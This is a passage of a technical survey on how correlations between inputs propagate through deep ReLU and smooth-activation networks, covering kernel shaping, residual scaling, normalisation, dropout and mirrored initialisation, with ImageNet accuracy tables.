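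The paper also proves that the network's map differs from the identity by at most 4η or 1 + η, whichever is smaller. At η = 0.9 the bound is 1.9, and no two correlations can differ by more than 2, so the theorem barely restricts the map at the values of η used in practice. The evidence for using those values comes from training results.

### Deep Kernel Shaping

The leaky-ReLU method developed from Deep Kernel Shaping, which Martens and colleagues introduced in 2021. Deep Kernel Shaping scales and shifts the input and output of an activation function, with four constants chosen to meet four conditions. Two require each layer to keep the signal's mean square at 1 if it starts there, and to neither grow nor shrink small deviations from 1. The other two require the whole network's correlation map to equal 0 at 0 and to have a chosen slope ζ, for example 1.5, at 1.

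The power series explains why two numbers are enough to control the whole map. Its coefficients bₙ are non-negative and sum to 1, and the slope at 1 is the sum of n·bₙ. If b₀ = 0, then ζ − 1 is the sum of (n − 1)·bₙ, which is at least the sum of the coefficients after b₁. With ζ = 1.5, b₁ is therefore at least 0.5, so the map cannot flatten out. Martens and colleagues keep ζ above 1 because ζ = 1 would make the network linear. They argue that the weights of a nearly linear network have to move a long way before it can compute anything nonlinear.

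ReLU does not fit this scheme. Scaling its input has the same effect as scaling its output, so one of the four constants is redundant. A leaky ReLU adds α as an adjustable constant, but without shifts its map always has slope 1 at correlation 1. Requiring the map to be 0 at 0 as well would force α = 1, which makes the network linear. The leaky-ReLU method therefore sets the map's value at 0 to η instead.

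### Training without shortcuts or normalisation

*Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022) compared these methods on ImageNet. The baseline was the ResNet, an image classifier with shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values over a batch of inputs. The "plain" networks have neither. Their filters start with every weight at zero except those at the centre, so at initialisation they process each image location separately, as a fully connected network would, and the correlation map applies. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and K-FAC is an optimiser that also accounts for the curvature of the loss. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent after 90 passes through the data.

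| Network | 50 layers, K-FAC | 50 layers, SGD | 101 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ReLU | 72.6 | 63.7 | 71.8 | 41.6 |
| Plain, Deep Kernel Shaping with softplus | 74.3 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 68.3 |
| Plain, shaped leaky ReLU | 74.6 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| Standard ResNet | 76.4 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU. Shaping helped most at 101 layers with SGD, where plain ReLU did worst. With K-FAC and twice as much training, the shaped 50-layer network reached 76.0%, compared with 76.6% for the ResNet. At 101 layers the difference was still 1.7 percentage points.

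A comparison with trainable slopes supports the explanation in terms of the map. At 101 layers with SGD, a leaky ReLU with a trainable slope reached 54.3% accuracy when the slope started at 0 and 66.3% when it started at 0.25. The fixed, shaped slope reached 70.0%. Accuracy rose as the initial Δ fell, even though training could change the slope in the first two cases.

The exact final correlation seems to matter much less than avoiding collapse. With smooth activations, the paper's networks have a map with slope 1 and a second derivative τ of at most 0.5 at correlation 1. The power series then implies that perpendicular inputs end with a cosine of at most τ/2, and so at most 0.25, whereas with the shaped leaky ReLUs they ended at 0.9 or 0.95. Yet with 50 layers and K-FAC, such softplus networks scored 74.4% and the leaky-ReLU networks 74.6%.

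### The randomness that shaping leaves

These calculations assume infinite width. Li and colleagues let depth and width n grow together, with slopes 1 + u/√n for positive inputs and 1 + v/√n for negative ones, where u and v are constants. This makes 2Δ ≈ (u − v)²/(2n), so Δ again shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. With t as the layer number divided by n, the correlation follows

dc = [((u − v)²/2)·R(−c) − c(1 − c²)/2] dt + (1 − c²) dB,

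where dB is again a Gaussian increment with variance dt. The term with R(−c) is the effect of the activation. The other two terms do not contain u or v and would be present in a linear network, because a random Gaussian matrix distorts angles.

Li and colleagues simulated 150 layers of 150 units with u = 0, v = −1 and a starting correlation of 0.3. The activation term alone would raise the correlation to only about 0.38, but by direct estimate the random term spreads the angles of individual networks by roughly 45 degrees. They also proved that 1/√n is the only useful rate for the slopes to approach 1, because a slower rate makes every correlation jump to 1 and a faster one leaves only the terms of a linear network.

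In a linear network, the angle between two inputs stays the same on average from layer to layer. But once the depth far exceeds the width, almost every draw of the weights makes the two inputs either parallel or opposite. If the starting angle is θ, they end up opposite with probability θ/π, which is also the share of gates that differ between the two inputs in a single ReLU layer.

### Biases and other weight variances

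Singh and Sreejith (2021), in *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights*, worked out how the weight and bias variances affect the map. Let the weights have variance σ²/n and give the biases any nonzero variance. If σ² is below 2, the signal's size settles at a constant value and the map becomes

(σ²/2)·R(x) + 1 − σ²/2.

The earlier example with biases is the case σ² = 1. In general, the map's slope at 1 is σ²/2, and each layer multiplies the gap by at most this factor. With σ² = 1.8, the gap for initially perpendicular inputs is at most 0.005 after 50 layers, less than half the gap under He initialisation without biases.

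Above σ² = 2 the signal grows without limit and this formula no longer applies, but Singh and Sreejith's simulations still showed every correlation converging to 1. The growing signal makes the biases negligible, so the map approaches R. At exactly σ² = 2 the signal's variance grows by the bias variance at each layer, so the biases at layer l contribute about 1/l of the total. Adding this effect to the recursion gives a gap of about 9π²/(8l²), a quarter of the gap without biases. So with independent zero-mean weights, no choice of weight and bias variances stops the correlations from converging to 1.

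### Subtracting the mean

Singh and Sreejith remove most of the effect of the ReLU outputs' positive mean by making the weights into each unit negatively correlated, so that they nearly sum to zero. In the limit of strong negative correlation and no biases, the map becomes

P(x) = (R(x) − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π),

which is the Pearson correlation of the ReLU outputs.

P has slope π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47 at correlation 1, so similar inputs move apart. Its attracting fixed point is 0, where the slope is 0.73. Distinct inputs therefore become perpendicular instead of parallel, and their original similarity fades exponentially with depth, which is faster than under R.

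The benefit of negatively correlated weights is clearest at moderate depth. Singh and Sreejith trained networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units to imitate other networks, and the networks trained faster with these weights than with He initialisation. They also saw overfitting in deeper networks and on complex tasks. A variant that draws one weight or bias per unit from a positive distribution did not overfit.

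Normalisation layers can have the same effect on the map. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each input's vector to mean 0 and variance 1 across the units. Applied before a ReLU, it leaves the map R unchanged, because the pre-activations of a wide random layer already average about zero and rescaling does not change a cosine. Applied after a ReLU, it subtracts the mean of the outputs and turns R into P.

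With batch normalisation, the output for one input depends on the rest of the batch, so in general there is no map for a single pair. But for a large batch of equally similar inputs, batch normalisation removes their shared component and again gives P. P's slope of 1.47 at correlation 1 is also the factor by which the squared size of the gradients grows per layer, which gives a factor of about 2 × 10⁸ over 50 layers.

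*Deep Learning without Shortcuts* tested batch and layer normalisation in ReLU networks without shortcuts. With SGD, batch normalisation raised accuracy from 63.7% to 72.6% at 50 layers, but only from 41.6% to 43.4% at 101. Layer normalisation lowered accuracy to 58.1% at 50 layers and 28.6% at 101. With K-FAC, neither made much difference at 50 layers. Normalisation alone did not make up for missing shortcuts in the deeper networks.

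### Residual connections

A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch of ordinary layers. To keep the signal's size constant, the paper multiplies the shortcut by w and the branch by √(1 − w²). If the branch applies one ReLU layer followed by a linear layer, the two contributions are uncorrelated and the map is

w²x + (1 − w²)·R(x).

This is the leaky-ReLU map with 2Δ = 1 − w², so the slope at 1 is still 1 and the gap after l blocks is about 9π²/(2(1 − w²)²l²). With w = 0.9, five blocks reduce the gap about as much as one ReLU layer. The paper states the equivalence with leaky ReLU as w² = α/(1 + α²), but its own formulas give w² = 2α/(1 + α²).

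Larger shortcut weights w improved training, as the map predicts. For 50-layer ReLU networks without normalisation, trained with SGD, accuracy rose from 63.7% at w = 0 to 72.4% at 0.5, 73.9% at 0.8 and 75.0% at 0.9. Combining w = 0.8 with shaped leaky ReLUs gave 76.0%, close to the standard ResNet's 76.3%.

Standard residual networks do not rescale the shortcut, but normalisation has a similar effect. With a normalisation layer at the start of each branch, every branch adds about the same variance, while the signal on the shortcut keeps accumulating. The branch of block l then supplies only about 1/(l + 1) of the total variance, so the effective number of ReLU layers grows logarithmically with depth. By direct calculation, 100 such blocks with one ReLU layer each raise the cosine between perpendicular inputs from 0 to about 0.64, compared with 0.996 for 100 plain layers.

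This suggests that current architectures need shaping less. Most large language models combine shortcuts with normalisation at the start of each branch, although their attention layers mix information between positions and need a separate analysis. In the 2022 experiments, shaping mainly replaced normalisation or shortcuts. Shaped residual networks without normalisation came within a point of standard ResNets or slightly exceeded them.

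### Dropout

Dropout switches off random units during training and keeps each one with probability p. The usual version multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/p, which preserves their mean but raises their mean square by the same factor. Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, show that the weight variance must therefore be 2p/n instead of 2/n. If the two inputs have independent dropout masks, the correlation map is

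p·R(x).

The map equals p at x = 1, so even two copies of the same input no longer stay identical. The correlation converges to a fixed point c* below 1, where the slope is p·Σ(c*). This slope determines the depth scale, the number of layers over which the distance to the fixed point shrinks by a factor of about 2.7.

| Share of units kept, p | Fixed point c* | Slope there | Depth scale in layers |
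|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.903 | 0.85 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.627 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.28 | 0.8 |

Dropout prevents the correlation from reaching 1, but the influence of the correlation's starting value decays exponentially with depth. Pretorius and colleagues confirmed the predicted depth scales in simulations, with the largest discrepancies at very low noise, where convergence is close to a power law.

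Fernandez Sarmiento showed in 2026 that for weak dropout, the depth scale grows like (1 − p)^(−1/3) for activations with a corner and like (1 − p)^(−1/2) for smooth ones. Under the same theory, it is better to concentrate dropout in the first layers, because more of the network then trains on the disturbed signal. In tests on images, speech and financial data, this improved fully connected networks most consistently and transformers less so.

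### Mirrored weights

The ReLU networks above with independent weights cannot pass on a negative correlation. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, avoid this by pairing units with opposite incoming weights, so that one has pre-activation z and the other −z. The next layer gives the two outputs opposite weights and receives the full signal, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z.

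The whole network is therefore linear at initialization, and in the infinite-width limit its correlation map is the identity, even for negative correlations. The network does not stay linear during training, because the two units in each pair are active for different inputs and receive different updates.

If the underlying weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they preserve all lengths and angles, the identity also holds at finite width. Small changes to the input then pass through the network without growing or shrinking in any direction, a property called dynamical isometry. Orthogonal weights alone cannot give an ordinary ReLU network this property, because ReLU sets part of the signal to zero.

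Burkholz and Dubatovka trained fully connected networks with one to ten hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mirrored weights consistently outperformed He initialisation, whose accuracy fell in the deeper networks. The orthogonal version of mirrored weights was the most reliable. The shaping experiments used much deeper networks, with 50 and 101 layers.

### Smooth activations at the critical point

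A smooth function looks like a straight line close to zero, so a smaller signal makes a layer more nearly linear. Hayou and colleagues use this property for tanh and for Swish, which multiplies z by its sigmoid. For these functions, the edge of chaos is a curve of weight and bias variances, not a single point. Moving along the curve towards zero bias shrinks the signal and brings each layer's correlation map arbitrarily close to the identity. For Swish, lowering the standard deviation of the biases from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the signal's settled variance from 2.13 to 0.14. At any fixed nonzero bias variance, the correlation still converges to 1, but more slowly.

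In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) study the end of this curve, where the biases are zero and the weight variance is 1/(φ′(0)²n). At this critical point, the signal's variance shrinks like 1/l with depth l. For tanh and sine, the correlation converges to a value that still depends on the inputs' original correlation and lengths.

The Taylor series of φ around zero explains this. If φ″(0) = 0, the first correction to a linear layer is the cubic term, which shrinks the covariance of two signals and the product of their sizes by the same factor, so the correlation does not change to this order. The remaining change in correlation is of order 1/l² per layer, and its sum over all layers is finite.

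If φ″(0) is not zero, the changes in correlation are of order 1/l, and their sum diverges unless the correlation approaches 1/2 or 1. Combette and colleagues describe this as inputs collapsing onto the same output. However, for inputs of equal length, their recursion changes the correlation ρ in proportion to (2ρ − 1)(ρ − 1). This makes 1/2 attracting and 1 repelling, so distinct inputs end up 60 degrees apart.

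The result requires φ to be bounded and differentiable, with φ(0) = 0, φ′(0) > 0 and a shrinking signal, which for φ″(0) = 0 means a negative third derivative. ReLU is neither bounded nor differentiable at zero. It also behaves identically at every scale, so shrinking the signal never makes the layer more linear. For this family of activations, designers have to reduce the change in slope at zero, as shaping does. The result is compatible with Joudaki and Hofmann's theorem that every nonlinear activation has a single attracting correlation, because their theorem holds the signal's size fixed.

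At the critical point, the neural tangent kernel also becomes proportional to the final correlation as depth grows, whereas for ReLU its normalised value tends to 1/4 for every pair of distinct inputs. The drawback is that the derivative of the output with respect to the input shrinks as a power of depth, even with orthogonal weights.

Finite width adds random errors, whose size here depends on the choice of weights. The relative error in the correlation grows like √(l/n) for l layers of n units with Gaussian weights, but stays near 1/√n at any depth with orthogonal weights, because the linear part of each layer then preserves angles and the nonlinear part fades. Combette and colleagues derive these rates for the size of a single signal and assume they carry over to pairs. In their simulations of sine networks with 512 units per layer, correlations that started near −0.5, 0 and 0.5 stayed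 close to those values with orthogonal weights. They wandered randomly with Gaussian weights, although their averages followed the prediction.

Li and colleagues get a similar effect for smooth activations by dividing the signal by a multiple of √n before the activation and multiplying by the same factor afterwards. With φ scaled so that φ′(0) = 1, the signal's size can explode unless (3/4)φ″(0)² + φ‴(0) ≤ 0. Tanh meets this condition. For softplus with its input shifted by x₀, the paper gives the condition as x₀ ≥ ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22, but the formula above gives x₀ ≥ ln(7/4) ≈ 0.56. The shift of 0.41 that earlier researchers had found numerically is therefore unstable, although the paper calls it stable.
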